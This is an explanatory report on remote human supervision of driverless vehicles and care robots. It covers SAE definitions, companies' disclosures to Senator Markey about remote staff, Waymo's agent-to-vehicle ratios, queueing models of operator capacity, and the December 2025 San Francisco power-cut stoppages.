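# Remote human supervision of autonomous systems that carry or care for vulnerable people

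## What does it mean to supervise an autonomous system from a distance?

In remote supervision, a person in one place oversees a machine working in another. Companies use it to run driverless taxis. Hospitals and care providers use versions of it for robots that fetch and carry items, cameras that watch patients who might fall, and software that takes a medical history and proposes a treatment. Some supervisors have a steering wheel or a joystick. Others click on a map, type an answer, or watch screens and speak through a loudspeaker. Remote supervision raises a particular difficulty when the machine carries or looks after a child, a frail or disabled adult, or a patient, because the driver or carer it replaces did a good deal besides operating equipment.

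*Fleet response* (2024), the American robotaxi company Waymo's account of its own procedure, gives an example of remote supervision. A car with nobody at the wheel comes to a building site where workers have set out traffic cones in an unusual pattern. The software cannot tell which lane the cones close, so it sends the question to an employee in an operations centre. The employee sees live video from the car's outside cameras and a three-dimensional model of what its sensors have detected, and can rewind the video to see how the situation arose. The employee then confirms which lane is closed. The car drives itself throughout. Its software keeps taking in sensor data while it waits, treats the answer as one more input, and then either proceeds or stops. A stopped car may set off again unaided; otherwise Waymo sends staff to retrieve it manually.

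### Four jobs with similar names

Most of the vocabulary for supervising autonomous systems remotely comes from *J3016* (2021), a standard from SAE International, the engineering society that also devised the levels of driving automation. *J3016* defines an automated driving system as the hardware and software that can together perform the whole "dynamic driving task" on a sustained basis. The task has six parts: steering, accelerating and braking, watching the road and recognising what is on it, responding to what is there, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to others.

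Remote driving is the "real-time performance of part or all" of the driving task by a distant person. In remote assistance, a distant person gives "information or advice" to a driverless vehicle when its automated system meets a situation it cannot manage, so that the trip can continue. The automated system still does all the driving during remote assistance.

Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee behind the standard, explained the difference between remote driving and remote assistance in an interview, SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021). In her example, a driverless car must cross a double yellow line into the oncoming lane to pass a double-parked vehicle, so it signals the operations centre. A person there who works the steering and brakes with a joystick is driving remotely, whereas one who sends instructions for the car to carry out by itself is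 providing remote assistance. The two might look identical from the pavement, but remote driving puts the vehicle in Level 3, where a human must stand ready to take over, and remote assistance puts it in Level 4, where the system must be able to bring itself to a stop without help.

Companies differ on whether their remote staff can drive the vehicle. In February 2026 US Senator Edward Markey questioned several companies about their remote staff. Aurora, a driverless-truck company, replied that its specialists can give information or advice but have no means of driving the truck (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). Tesla replied that its operators ordinarily advise but may take direct control as a last resort, starting at no more than 2 mph and never exceeding 10 mph.

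Remote monitoring means continuously watching one or more systems or patients and having to notice trouble without a prompt. Hans and Walter (2025), in *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving*, describe the remote monitor of a vehicle as an observer with only indirect influence on it. Shi, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles*, do not treat monitoring as a separate mode, since a remote driver or assistant watches while doing something else. That is reasonable for traffic, but the separate term is useful when vulnerable people are involved, because some hospital staff spend whole shifts only watching, and a passenger who has fainted needs somebody to notice whether or not the car needs help with driving.

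Rider support staff talk to passengers through the vehicle's speakers and microphones. SAE's definition of remote assistance covers advice to the vehicle but not conversation with the passenger. BSI (2023), Britain's national standards body, also includes support and information for the vehicle's occupants. Practice varies too. Tesla's remote operators speak with riders over two-way audio when a rider asks for help. Motional, a robotaxi developer, told Markey that the agents who advise its cars have only the exterior cameras and sensors and cannot see or hear the cabin. An agent could therefore guide a car past an obstacle without knowing that the passenger was crying.

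### Answering a request and noticing trouble

The software had already detected that something was wrong, so the employee who settled the question about the cones did not have to. SAE International's standard calls this readiness to respond "receptivity," and it requires much less of a person than monitoring does. SAE's examples are a fire alarm and a ringing telephone, which a person can notice without having monitored either one.

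According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), its agents respond to specific requests from the driving system and do not continuously watch one or more vehicles. Tesla's operators monitor a queue of help requests rather than the cars themselves. Shi and colleagues also allow for what they call proactive assistance, in which a person who happens to be monitoring notices something such as a vehicle defect and steps in without being asked.

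A service that only answers requests can deal only with trouble that someone or something has already detected. A self-driving car requests help when oddly placed traffic cones make it unclear how to proceed. A passenger having a stroke on the back seat doesn't affect the driving task, so no request goes out unless a cabin sensor, the passenger or someone watching raises the alarm.

Telling a supervisor to keep a general eye on things does little to help. Shi and colleagues argue that effective monitoring depends on a defined objective, meaning that the supervisor has to know what to detect, identify or react to. Scanning the road ahead for obstacles, for example, does not amount to looking after the passenger.

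### Advising a machine and controlling it

Driving software works in three stages. It senses its surroundings, plans a path through them, and acts by moving the steering, throttle and brakes. Shi and colleagues sort remote work by the stage at which the human's input enters. In an example from SAE, a car stops for an object that appears too large to drive over, and a remote assistant looks through the car's cameras and sees an empty bag. If the assistant tells the car that the object is a bag, that input enters at the sense stage. A suggested path around a building site enters at the plan stage. Both count as remote assistance, because the software still does the driving and can check, alter or refuse the input. A person who sends commands straight to the steering or brakes is a remote driver, and those commands enter at the act stage.

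The equipment on an operator's desk does not determine whether their work counts as assistance. An operator could turn a steering wheel only to show how a human would get round an object, and the software could treat the movement as a hint. On this account, that would still be assistance.

People disagree about what counts as remote driving. The autonomous-vehicle safety specialist Philip Koopman wrote in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that the company has remote human drivers "in a very real sense", though not full teleoperators. BSI's definition of remote driving includes a person who only monitors the road "with a view to immediate and safety-critical intervention", so a supervisor who watches and brakes only if necessary is driving, even on a day when they never brake. Waymo's reply to Markey described a tool for moving a car that has stopped in the lane next to the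 shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained agent could prompt the car to creep forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, until it was out of the way. Waymo classes none of its work as remote driving, and wrote that nobody had used the tool outside training. It is hard to say from the description alone whether using it would count as remote driving.

A remote assistant who advises a vehicle without driving it can still cause harm by giving wrong advice. If the assistant reports that a detected object is harmless, the software may disregard the object and become less able to avoid a collision. For that reason, Shi and colleagues argue that the assistant must keep watching whenever the advice takes a vehicle outside its operational design domain, the conditions its makers designed it for.

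Asking who raises the alarm and who acts on it is equally useful in care and medicine. The table shows typical arrangements, but individual products differ.

| Setting | What starts the supervisor's work | What the supervisor can do |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxi with remote assistance | A request from the vehicle | Advise the system |
| Driverless car with remote driving | A request, or a trip that needs a human driver | Control the vehicle |
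| Care robot that works alone until it gets stuck | A request from the robot | Advise it, or take over its wheels or arm |
| Telepresence robot that a distant carer steers around a home | A call or a planned visit | Control the robot and talk to the person |
| Hospital monitoring by video or heart trace | The watcher must notice, with some help from alarms | Speak to the patient or send a nurse |
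| AI consultation with a clinician on call | A referral from the software or the patient | Advise, or take over the case |
| AI consultation in which a clinician approves each decision | Every case, as it arrives | Approve, change or block the decision |

A clinician who approves an AI system's treatment plans responds to cases as they arrive in a queue, but must also notice errors that the software has not flagged. In hospital monitoring, heart-trace alarms alert the person watching to some problems they would otherwise have to notice themselves. That person usually has no machine to control, and helps by speaking to the patient or calling a nurse who is near enough to come.

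### The minimal risk condition

A Level 4 vehicle must be able to reach a minimal risk condition by itself when no supervisor answers or the answer does not help. SAE International defines this as "a stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. FAME's *Minimal risk condition* (2023), an entry in an EU-funded glossary, gives two examples. A car on a motorway with a minor sensor fault might move to the hard shoulder, slow gently and switch on its hazard lights, while a slow town shuttle with a damaged front sensor might halt on the spot. Aurora builds its remote service on the same idea. Interiano wrote that if no specialist responds, the truck should be no less safe and would do something like pull off the freeway.

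In *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) stress that a stop meant to minimize risk can still leave more risk than people would accept. Several of them had earlier simulated a remotely driven car that loses its connection on a city street and brakes in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. They judged that fallback unsafe under their assumptions. Remote help can also leave a car without a reliable fallback. For example, a car may call an operator to guide it through a building site that is outside its design conditions. If the connection degrades halfway, the operator can no longer guide the car properly, and the automated system may be unable to perform a proper stop there.

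The definition is also limited for vulnerable passengers because it considers only the risk of a crash. A car stopped on the hard shoulder with its hazard lights on has reached its minimal risk condition even if the passenger has stopped breathing. Aurora's trucks carry freight, so this problem hardly arises for them. In care work, there may be no stable stopped state. A robot that freezes while lifting someone out of bed leaves that person in mid-air. Medical software can always decline to advise and refer the patient elsewhere, but doing so does not stop the illness.

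### Latency and response time

Latency is the time data take to travel between the system and the supervisor. Companies may state it one way or as a round trip, which takes about twice as long. Waymo gives a median one-way latency of roughly 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad, so the total travel time for a question and its answer is roughly 300 to 500 milliseconds.

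Response time is the whole wait:

response time = time in the queue + transmission both ways + time to look, decide and enter an answer

Waymo told Markey that the average wait for advice, including round-trip latency, is "a matter of seconds". Most of that must be the time the human takes to respond. Latency affects a remote driver more, because every correction has to travel over the link.

When nobody requests help, response time has to be measured from the event itself. If a passenger collapses and ten minutes pass before anyone notices, the response time is over ten minutes, however quickly the supervisor then speaks to them. Help in person takes even longer because somebody has to travel.

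### Who is vulnerable, and what the driver used to do

SAE International defines a passenger as a user with no role in operating the vehicle, but passengers still have some tasks. If a Waymo car pulls over, the company asks riders to stay inside with their seat belts on and contact its support staff through the car or the app. If the car detects a collision, support staff call the rider. These instructions are easy for a healthy adult who is awake, but they may not be for a vulnerable person, someone who may be unable to notice danger, call for help or leave unaided because of age, disability, illness or loss of consciousness.

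A person may have some of those abilities and lack others. A wheelchair user may smell smoke and call for help, but still need somebody to lower a ramp. A deaf passenger can walk away from a stopped car but may miss instructions from its speakers. A four-year-old may be able to open the door but then step out into traffic. A fit adult can also become vulnerable during a journey, for example by fainting. If a passenger cannot call, someone or something has to notice the problem unprompted. Even an attentive remote supervisor is not enough for passengers who cannot get out by themselves, because they need someone at the vehicle to help them.

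An onboard driver supplied much of this as a matter of course, and none of it appears among the six parts of the dynamic driving task. A driver may do any of the following in an ordinary week:

- notice that a passenger has gone grey or is slurring words, and head for a hospital
- wake someone who has slept past the stop
- calm a frightened child, or a person with dementia who no longer knows where the car is going
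- check a belt, secure a wheelchair, lift a walking frame into the boot
- help someone out and up the steps, and wait until a relative opens the door

A carer looks after people more, and more closely, than a driver does. Carers turn a person in bed, steady them on the way to the toilet, and notice an uneaten lunch or a new bruise. A clinician in the room sees how a patient walks in and can catch one who faints. SAE's standard lists managing emergencies and responding to customer requests among a fleet operator's functions, so the company takes on some of these duties when there is no longer a driver. A remote worker can in principle perform the duties that require only seeing and speaking, provided a camera points the right way and someone is watching the feed. Lifting someone requires a robot or another person on the spot.

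## Who supervises driverless vehicles now, and how many does each person cover?

Before 2026, the companies that run driverless vehicles in the United States published little about their remote staff. On 3 February 2026, Senator Markey sent 14 questions to seven of them: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. The next day, Waymo's chief safety officer revealed at a Senate hearing that some of its remote assistants work in the Philippines, as Axios reported in *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). All seven companies had replied by the end of March. Only Waymo said how many remote staff it has on duty, and no company disclosed how often its vehicles request help.

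### Staff, sites and shifts

The table sets out what the companies told Markey about where their remote staff work, for how long, and in what numbers.

| Company | Where remote staff work | Shifts and breaks | Number of staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora (trucks) | Coppell, Texas, and Pittsburgh | 12 hours, with lunch and other breaks | Not given |
| May Mobility | Ann Arbor, Michigan | About 8 hours, including 80 minutes of breaks | "Relatively small" |
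| Motional | Las Vegas | Not given | Not given |
| Nuro | United States, sites not named | Not given | Not given |
| Tesla | Austin and Palo Alto | 7.5 hours of active work, plus an hour of breaks | Not given |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines | Typically 9 hours | About 70 on duty at any time |
| Zoox | Several US centres, not named | "Regular breaks", hours not given | Not given |

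Most of these people do similar work. May Mobility's agents approve or suggest manoeuvres outside the vehicle's pre-approved behaviour. At Motional, a car that meets a blocked pick-up area stops and sends a proposed plan to an agent, who accepts it or suggests another, such as two lane changes in a row. Waymo's agents also do simpler jobs, such as checking whether a car is empty or clean. Zoox wrote that its "tacticians" monitor the fleet but become involved with a car only when that car sends a request for help.

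Aurora has the longest shifts of the four companies that gave hours. Interiano wrote that its specialists work 12-hour day or night shifts, three or four days a week, and must leave their workstations during breaks. May Mobility requires a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked and a half-hour lunch, which leaves just under seven hours at the desk. Neither company explained how it set its schedule. Twelve hours may be tolerable if questions are occasional but much too long if they are constant, and Aurora did not disclose how often its specialists answer them.

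At Waymo, a tired agent can log out at any moment, and the system sends the next request to a colleague. This works because agents aren't assigned particular cars. A supervisor responsible for a fixed set of vehicles would have to hand over the whole set to someone else before leaving.

Training varies by company. Motional's takes about 60 days and includes practice on a closed course. May Mobility starts its agents on simulations, then has them work with live vehicles on private roads and finally, under supervision, on public ones. Waymo certifies each agent separately for each type of request, repeats the certification every six months, and withdraws it immediately after a mistake. Waymo and Motional measure how quickly agents handle requests and whether they handle them properly. None of the seven companies said it trains agents in first aid or in calming a child or a passenger with dementia,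 but Markey had not asked about either.

Waymo's agents in the Philippines have drawn the most political criticism. They make up about half of its agents, hold Philippine driving licences, and must speak English at an upper-intermediate level. Senator Edward J. Markey's office objected in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) that road rules differ between countries, that foreign law may govern the data, and that messages take longer to arrive. Republican congressman Buddy Carter has also raised concerns about the overseas staff, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Waymo answered that it trains these agents in the road rules of the places they serve and keeps the most complex work in the United States.

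Motional also has a few agents without a US licence, because a physical disability prevents them from getting one. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey seems right to have treated this as a different matter from Waymo's policy, because agents who advise a car need to know the road rules and judge a scene well, but don't need to be able to press a pedal. A licence is also only a rough test of whether someone knows the rules.

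### What Tesla's operators may do

Six of the companies told Markey that their remote staff do not drive the vehicles. Tesla's may do so as a last resort, within the 10 mph limit. According to Tesla's letter, the car must be stationary when the operator takes over, and the software must first check the quality of the connection and the health of the vehicle. Tesla says it allows this so that an operator can move a badly placed car at once, without waiting for field staff or police to reach it.

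Operators have milder options to try first. They can move the car a short distance forwards or backwards, change its destination, restart its systems, and lock or unlock its doors. They also answer calls from riders, so a passenger who feels ill could ask one to redirect the car to a hospital. Tesla did not describe its operators doing this, and it would still depend on the passenger asking.

An operator who is driving one car remotely cannot respond to another, and so covers only one vehicle during that time. This is manageable if it happens rarely, but Tesla withheld how often it does. Markey's staff found that omission especially worrying because Tesla can drive its cars remotely and has a history of selling a driver-assistance product under the name "Full Self-Driving".

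Tesla's fleet is also too small to show how the arrangement would work at scale. A Chinese newspaper report on the Austin service, *奥斯汀全域解锁无人Robotaxi服务！特斯拉官宣落地背后* (刘, 2026), put the number of Tesla cars running without a human supervisor on board at about 20 in June 2026. Tesla had 42 robotaxis registered in Texas, and Waymo had 577 authorised there. In September, *Tesla's active robotaxi fleet in Austin crashes back to 8 vehicles* (Lambert, 2026) reported only eight active cars in Austin over a week. A company could give eight cars a supervisor each without much strain, so a fleet that size doesn't show how many operators Tesla would need for a thousand.

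### Waymo's 70 agents

Waymo published enough in February 2026 for some arithmetic. According to Waymo, about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any given time. The fleet had 3,000 vehicles, which drove more than four million miles and gave more than 400,000 rides a week. A week has 168 hours, so:

- 3,000 vehicles ÷ 70 agents ≈ 43 vehicles per agent
- 400,000 trips ÷ 168 hours ÷ 70 agents ≈ 34 trips per agent per hour
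- 4,000,000 miles ÷ 168 hours ÷ 70 agents ≈ 340 miles per agent per hour

Futurism soon reported the first of these as "roughly one human agent per 41 or so vehicles", slightly below the correct figure of 43. No Waymo agent watches 43 screens at once.

Agents take requests from a shared pool, so one may advise a car in San Francisco and, a minute later, a car in another state. Each agent handles at most one car at a time, and Waymo wrote that an exchange typically lasts only seconds. If a passenger collapsed unnoticed, having one agent for every ten cars would be no better than having one for every 43, because no request would reach an agent.

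The figure of 43 cars per agent includes cars that are charging, being cleaned or parked. The fleet drives four million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles an hour. Waymo did not publish an average speed, but if cars in service average 15 mph, including stops at traffic lights, about 1,600 would be on the road at a typical moment, or 23 per agent. At 20 mph, there would be about 1,200, or 17 per agent.

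Many of those cars are empty. Hubbard (2026) reported in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that nearly half of Waymo's miles carried no passenger in the third quarter of 2026, according to state data. If the share was similar across the fleet in February, each agent on duty corresponded to around ten occupied cars. The trip figures give a similar result. If trips last 20 minutes each, which is a guess, 34 trips an hour means about 11 in progress at once. Both results are averages over a whole week, and a Friday evening will be busier than a Tuesday before dawn.

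Only Waymo's Event Response Team, based entirely in the United States, deals with collisions, the police and towing. The American centres have about half of all agents, so the team can't be larger than that. If the same split holds among the 70 agents on duty, at most 35 people at any moment are trained to handle a crash, so each would cover at least 86 fleet vehicles. An agent who spends an hour arranging a tow still counts as on duty but doesn't answer routine questions, such as those about traffic cones, during that time.

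Waymo also employs many more agents than the 70 on duty at any time. Staffing one desk around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or just over four people working 40 hours each, so 70 desks would need about 300 agents, before allowing for holidays and sickness. That figure excludes rider support staff. Waymo did not say how many it has, although their number matters more to a frightened or confused passenger than the number of people advising the car.

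The fleet has since grown. It had 4,000 vehicles in October, and Waymo plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). The company aims to have 8,000 by the end of 2026 and already gives more than half a million paid rides a week (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). Dividing October's fleet by February's staff would give a misleading ratio, because Waymo adjusts its staffing to forecasts of demand. At February's ratio, 20,000 vehicles would need about 470 agents on duty. Waymo expects to need proportionately fewer, because requests for help from its cars have become less frequent per mile as the software improves.

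### Fixed ratios in China

Chinese regulators long required roughly one remote safety operator for every three vehicles on the road but have since loosened the requirement, according to Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents* (2026). The item attributes the rule to concern for road safety and fear that millions of taxi drivers would lose their jobs. It also presents the comparison with Waymo's staffing as proof of how far ahead Waymo is.

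The Chinese and Waymo figures can't be compared directly because they measure different things. Chinese regulators set their figure as a minimum level of staffing, partly to protect employment, so it shows little about how many cars an operator could have handled. Waymo's figure of 43 cars per person is its whole fleet, including parked cars, divided by the staff on duty. The jobs may also differ, since a person with three cars could plausibly watch all of them, which nobody at Waymo tries to do.

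Companies have a financial reason to want fewer remote staff per car. Wang Haojun, finance chief of the Chinese robotaxi company Pony.ai, told 刘's newspaper that the cost of running the service matters as much as the cost of the vehicle. He counted remote operators among the large running costs, along with ground crews, charging, insurance and maintenance. Zhou Guang, head of the driving-software company DeepRoute.ai, said in the same report that operators have to work out which problems need a response in seconds and which can wait for minutes. A car stuck behind a parked lorry can often wait, but a company that sorts its queue only by the needs of the vehicles would not recognise that a choking passenger needs help at once.

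### How often vehicles ask for help

The missing figure is how often vehicles send requests. Suppose, hypothetically, that each request occupies an agent for 30 seconds. At Waymo's 340 miles per agent per hour, one request every 100 miles would give an agent three or four requests an hour, which would take less than two minutes to handle. One request every ten miles would give the agent 34 an hour, which would take 17 minutes. There are 43 vehicles per agent in both cases, but the second agent has far less time to spare when something goes wrong.

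Seventy people plainly cannot be steering 3,000 cars, but the ratio alone does not show how often each car needs help. A car could send requests several times a day or once a month. Human Progress took the ratio as proof that the software handles the vast majority of situations without human input, which may well be true but does not follow from the ratio.

Motional wrote in its letter that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 but account for only about 6% now, because its cars have become better at changing lanes and going around things. This shows progress on one kind of problem, but not whether the total has fallen, since other kinds of request could have replaced the old ones. Waymo wrote that its cars resolve the vast majority of their own requests before an agent answers. If so, the number of requests overstates how much the cars depend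 on people.

On 20 December 2025 a power cut knocked out traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco, and many Waymo cars sent requests for an agent to confirm that they could cross. California defines a "stoppage event" as a stop of 120 seconds or more in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo (2026) told the state's Public Utilities Commission that its cars recorded 1,593 such stops in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., an average of nearly two for each of the 829 vehicles that drove there for at least part of that time. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and staff or emergency workers had to retrieve the rest of the cars.

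These figures do not measure how often cars request help. A car that gets an answer within seconds may never appear in the data as a stop, while one that sits in a traffic jam for two minutes can be counted even though it needed no help. Waymo pointed out that some of the 1,593 stops had ordinary causes such as traffic, and that only an expert reviewing each one could tell whether the help had been necessary. SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority, wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled. That is more than Waymo had in the area, so the authority probably counted each stop as a separate car.

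Zoox said in its letter that it tracks in real time how busy its tacticians are. When they are stretched, it can bring in more of them, move work to another centre, or offer fewer robotaxis to the public. It did not say how busy the tacticians usually are, or at what point it starts withdrawing cars.

### The dispute over disclosure

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey wants companies to publish how often their cars request help from remote staff. It argues that if people often help the cars, the companies have exaggerated how autonomous they are. It adds that regulators cannot judge the risk of relying on remote staff without knowing how much the cars rely on them, and that each company now sets its own standards for qualifications, shifts and acceptable delay. The companies had assured Markey that their software would reject dangerous advice, but his staff doubted this, citing a Waymo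 car that passed a stopped school bus after an agent gave it wrong information.

The companies replied mainly that the figures are trade secrets. Waymo wrote that releasing them would show competitors its engineering progress and expansion plans, and would be a risk to national security. Nuro was worried about security and privacy. Waymo also argued that the raw number of requests is "not material" to understanding how well its system drives, and May Mobility warned that the numbers could be misleading because companies count differently.

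The objection about counting is fair, because one company might record a session whenever a car sends a query and another only when an agent answers. Markey had partly allowed for this by asking for both the number of sessions and the proportion in which a person's input changed the car's plan. That proportion would separate real dependence on people from routine confirmations. A common definition of a session would solve much of the remaining problem.

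Waymo also has a point about driving performance, since a car that asks for help often may simply be cautious. That weakens Markey's first argument but not his second, because the number of requests determines how long a car or a passenger waits for a person. Waymo itself blamed a surge of requests for its slow responses during the power cut. Koopman argues that the robotaxi and its remote assistant should be judged on whether they are acceptably safe together, and the assistant's workload is relevant to that.

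Trade secrecy is a better reason to withhold figures from newspapers than from a regulator. Aurora offered to brief Markey privately, and Waymo complained that a letter to a senator carries no legal guarantee of confidentiality. Local officials have had no more success than Markey. At a hearing in San Francisco on 2 March 2026, Waymo's representatives apologised for the disruption during the power cut and described a new system for putting urgent problems first. SFCTA reported that they declined to say when the company would be able to respond faster or to give the ratio of remote operators to the operating fleet, although Waymo had published figures of 70 agents and 3,000 vehicles two weeks earlier.

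Markey has asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road-safety regulator, to investigate, and Axios reported that he was working on legislation to regulate remote assistance. Such a law would need a definition of a stoppage event, and California already has one that applies to every robotaxi company it licenses to carry passengers. Waymo reports stoppages to the state every quarter. It voluntarily released the figures for the power cut but still claims that the rest are confidential.

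## How many vehicles can one person serve before requests pile up?

A company can estimate how many vehicles one person can serve if it knows how often the vehicles need help and how long each request takes. Robotics researchers have used a simple formula for this since the early 2000s, and call centres use a more exact one for groups of staff. Both formulas work well when vehicles get into difficulty at different times. But in San Francisco in December 2025, and in the Chinese city of Wuhan three months later, large numbers of robotaxis got into difficulty at the same time.

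### Fan-out

A robot that needs little attention leaves its operator free to look after others. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, turned this into a calculation. They measured a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, which is how long it can run acceptably with nobody attending to it. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to put it right. One period of neglect and one interaction make a full cycle, so the robot takes up this share of the operator's attention:

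attention demand = interaction time ÷ (neglect time + interaction time)

Fan-out, the estimated number of robots one person can handle, is the inverse of that share:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Suppose a car runs for 600 seconds between requests, and each request takes the operator 30 seconds. While that car runs by itself, the operator has time to serve 600 ÷ 30 = 20 others, which makes 21 cars in all.

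Interaction time is hard to measure because part of it is thinking, which leaves no trace on the controls. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood described how to measure the fan-out itself and the time a robot stays active, and then used the equation to calculate interaction effort.

A fan-out of 21 is the maximum because it leaves the operator no idle time. It works only if each car requests help just as the operator finishes with the previous one. If the same 21 cars requested help at random times, a request would wait about 95 seconds on average before the operator got to it.

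Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, added waiting to the formula. Corbin, Kunzi and Yue (2009), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAV's*, a student presentation on that work, explain where the time goes. A drone may wait in a queue while the operator deals with other drones. It may also wait because the operator has lost track of events and takes time to respond to a new situation. With both delays included:

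fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each request in the earlier example waits 30 seconds, the result is 600 ÷ (30 + 30) + 1 = 11 cars, about half as many.

The formula counts all waiting as operator time. That is fair for the seconds an operator spends working out what is going on, but less so for queueing, when the operator is busy with another car. The estimate of 11 is still fairly good, because if 11 such cars requested help at random times, the average wait would be about 23 seconds, close to the 30 seconds allowed.

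Cummings and Mitchell studied management by exception, a form of high automation in which the software carries on unless a person objects. There should be little queueing under this arrangement, but they found that delays from lost situation awareness alone still cut operators' capacity by 36% compared with the formula without waiting. A cut of that size would reduce 21 cars per person to 13. However, the figure comes from people who each had a set of drones to keep track of, while Waymo's agents have no cars of their own. The agents do still have to make sense of an unfamiliar street each time a request comes in.

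Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, argues that the older fan-out models are too optimistic, partly because their variables mix up what the robot can do with how the operator behaves. For example, a nervous operator who checks on a robot every minute will shorten its measured neglect time, which makes the robot look less capable than it is.

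Neglect time also depends on what the supervisor is there to protect. Suppose the operator had to look into each car's cabin for ten seconds, in case a passenger had fallen ill, and could look away for two minutes between checks. The fan-out would be 120 ÷ 10 + 1 = 13, with no time left for requests. Better driving software would not raise that number, because the passenger's condition determines how long the operator can safely look away.

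### Sharing requests among a pool of agents

Fan-out describes one operator with a fixed set of vehicles. Waymo's agents take requests from a shared pool, an arrangement usually modeled with the Erlang C formula. The formula, which A. K. Erlang devised for telephone exchanges in 1917, gives the chance that a request has to wait when several agents answer a single queue.

Let *c* be the number of agents, *s* the average time to handle a request, and *a* the average number of requests arriving during that time. If 600 requests an hour arrive and each takes 30 seconds, *a* is 5, meaning that on average five agents are busy. Then:

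- *B* = (*aᶜ* ÷ *c*!) × *c* ÷ (*c* − *a*)
- *A* = the sum of *aᵏ* ÷ *k*! for every *k* from 0 to *c* − 1
- chance of waiting = *B* ÷ (*A* + *B*)
- average wait = chance of waiting × *s* ÷ (*c* − *a*)

The important part is *c* − *a*, the number of agents who are free on average. As it shrinks towards zero, the wait shoots up. For ten agents who take 30 seconds per request, the formula gives these results:

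| Requests per hour | Utilisation | Chance of waiting | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 50% | 4% | 0.2 seconds |
| 900 | 75% | 31% | 4 seconds |
| 1,080 | 90% | 67% | 20 seconds |
| 1,140 | 95% | 83% | 50 seconds |
| 1,188 | 99% | 96% | Nearly 5 minutes |
| 1,200 or more | 100% | Certain, in the end | Grows without limit |

Passengers would barely notice an increase from 600 requests an hour to 900, but an increase from 1,140 to 1,188 makes the wait nearly six times as long. A manager who watches only average waits would therefore get little warning that agents are close to their limit, and would do better to watch utilisation, the share of time agents spend on requests.

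Waits are so short on a quiet day largely because the ten agents share a single queue. If each agent had their own cars and their own queue, 600 requests an hour would mean an average wait of 30 seconds instead of 0.2, because cars could be waiting for one agent while another agent was idle. Adding more agents to the shared queue shortens waits further, even when each agent is just as busy. At 95% utilisation, the average wait among cars that have to wait is a minute with ten agents, but under nine seconds with 70.

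All of this assumes that requests arrive independently and at a steady average rate. If one car meets a burst water main, for example, that must not make another car more likely to need help in the same minute. The formula also assumes that handling times vary in a particular random way, that agents answer requests in order, and that nobody gives up waiting, but those assumptions matter less here. Assuming independent, steady arrivals is reasonable for ordinary trouble such as a badly parked van.

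Pooling agents fails when one cause affects many cars. Suppose 800 cars each need a 30-second answer. Spread over an hour, those requests would keep fewer than seven agents busy, and a team of ten could handle them easily. If all 800 came at once, ten agents would need 40 minutes to answer them, and 70 agents would need nearly six. Answering every car within a minute would take 400 agents, or 800 agents for twice as many cars. The savings from pooling disappear because all the cars need help at the same time.

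### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

The December power cut tested the assumption on a working fleet. A Waymo car treats a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but if it asks an agent to confirm that it can cross, it waits for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the company set up these checks as a precaution when it had few cars, and they worked in smaller outages. That Saturday, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals and made nearly 1,600 stops of two minutes or more.

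Some traffic signals failed as early as noon, but Waymo told the state regulator in a filing that it had no notable difficulty for several hours. At about 5 p.m., confirmation requests rose well above normal, agents took longer to answer, and some cars stood still at junctions. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5.55 p.m.

By then the cars were in other people's way, according to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). A stalled Waymo blocked an ambulance that had set out at 5.14 p.m. Staff rang the company's hotline for emergency services at 5.28 and again at 5.55 to ask when someone would come, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Another car blocked a street near a burning building, and a dispatcher who rang about it was still on hold ten minutes later. Seven reports concerned stalled Waymos blocking public transport, with one transit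 vehicle delayed by 41 minutes.

Calls to the hotline also backed up. Emergency dispatchers called it 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m., and the calls took two hours and 36 minutes in total. One lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold, while the dispatch centre was receiving about 40% more emergency calls than usual. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo directly. California has since set a 30-second limit for answering such calls.

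A similar but smaller incident had happened earlier, on 8 June 2025. Dispatchers called the hotline five times, for a total of 38 minutes, but got no effective response until the mayor sent a text message.

These two queues lengthen each other. A car that waits too long for an agent blocks a street, someone calls the hotline about it, and Waymo has to find a person to answer the call and perhaps another to fetch the car. If a passenger is inside, Waymo's rider support staff are also supposed to get in touch. One unanswered request about a traffic light can therefore make work for three or four people. When the regulator asked whether the stopped cars had passengers and how those passengers got out, Waymo described its usual procedure but gave no number.

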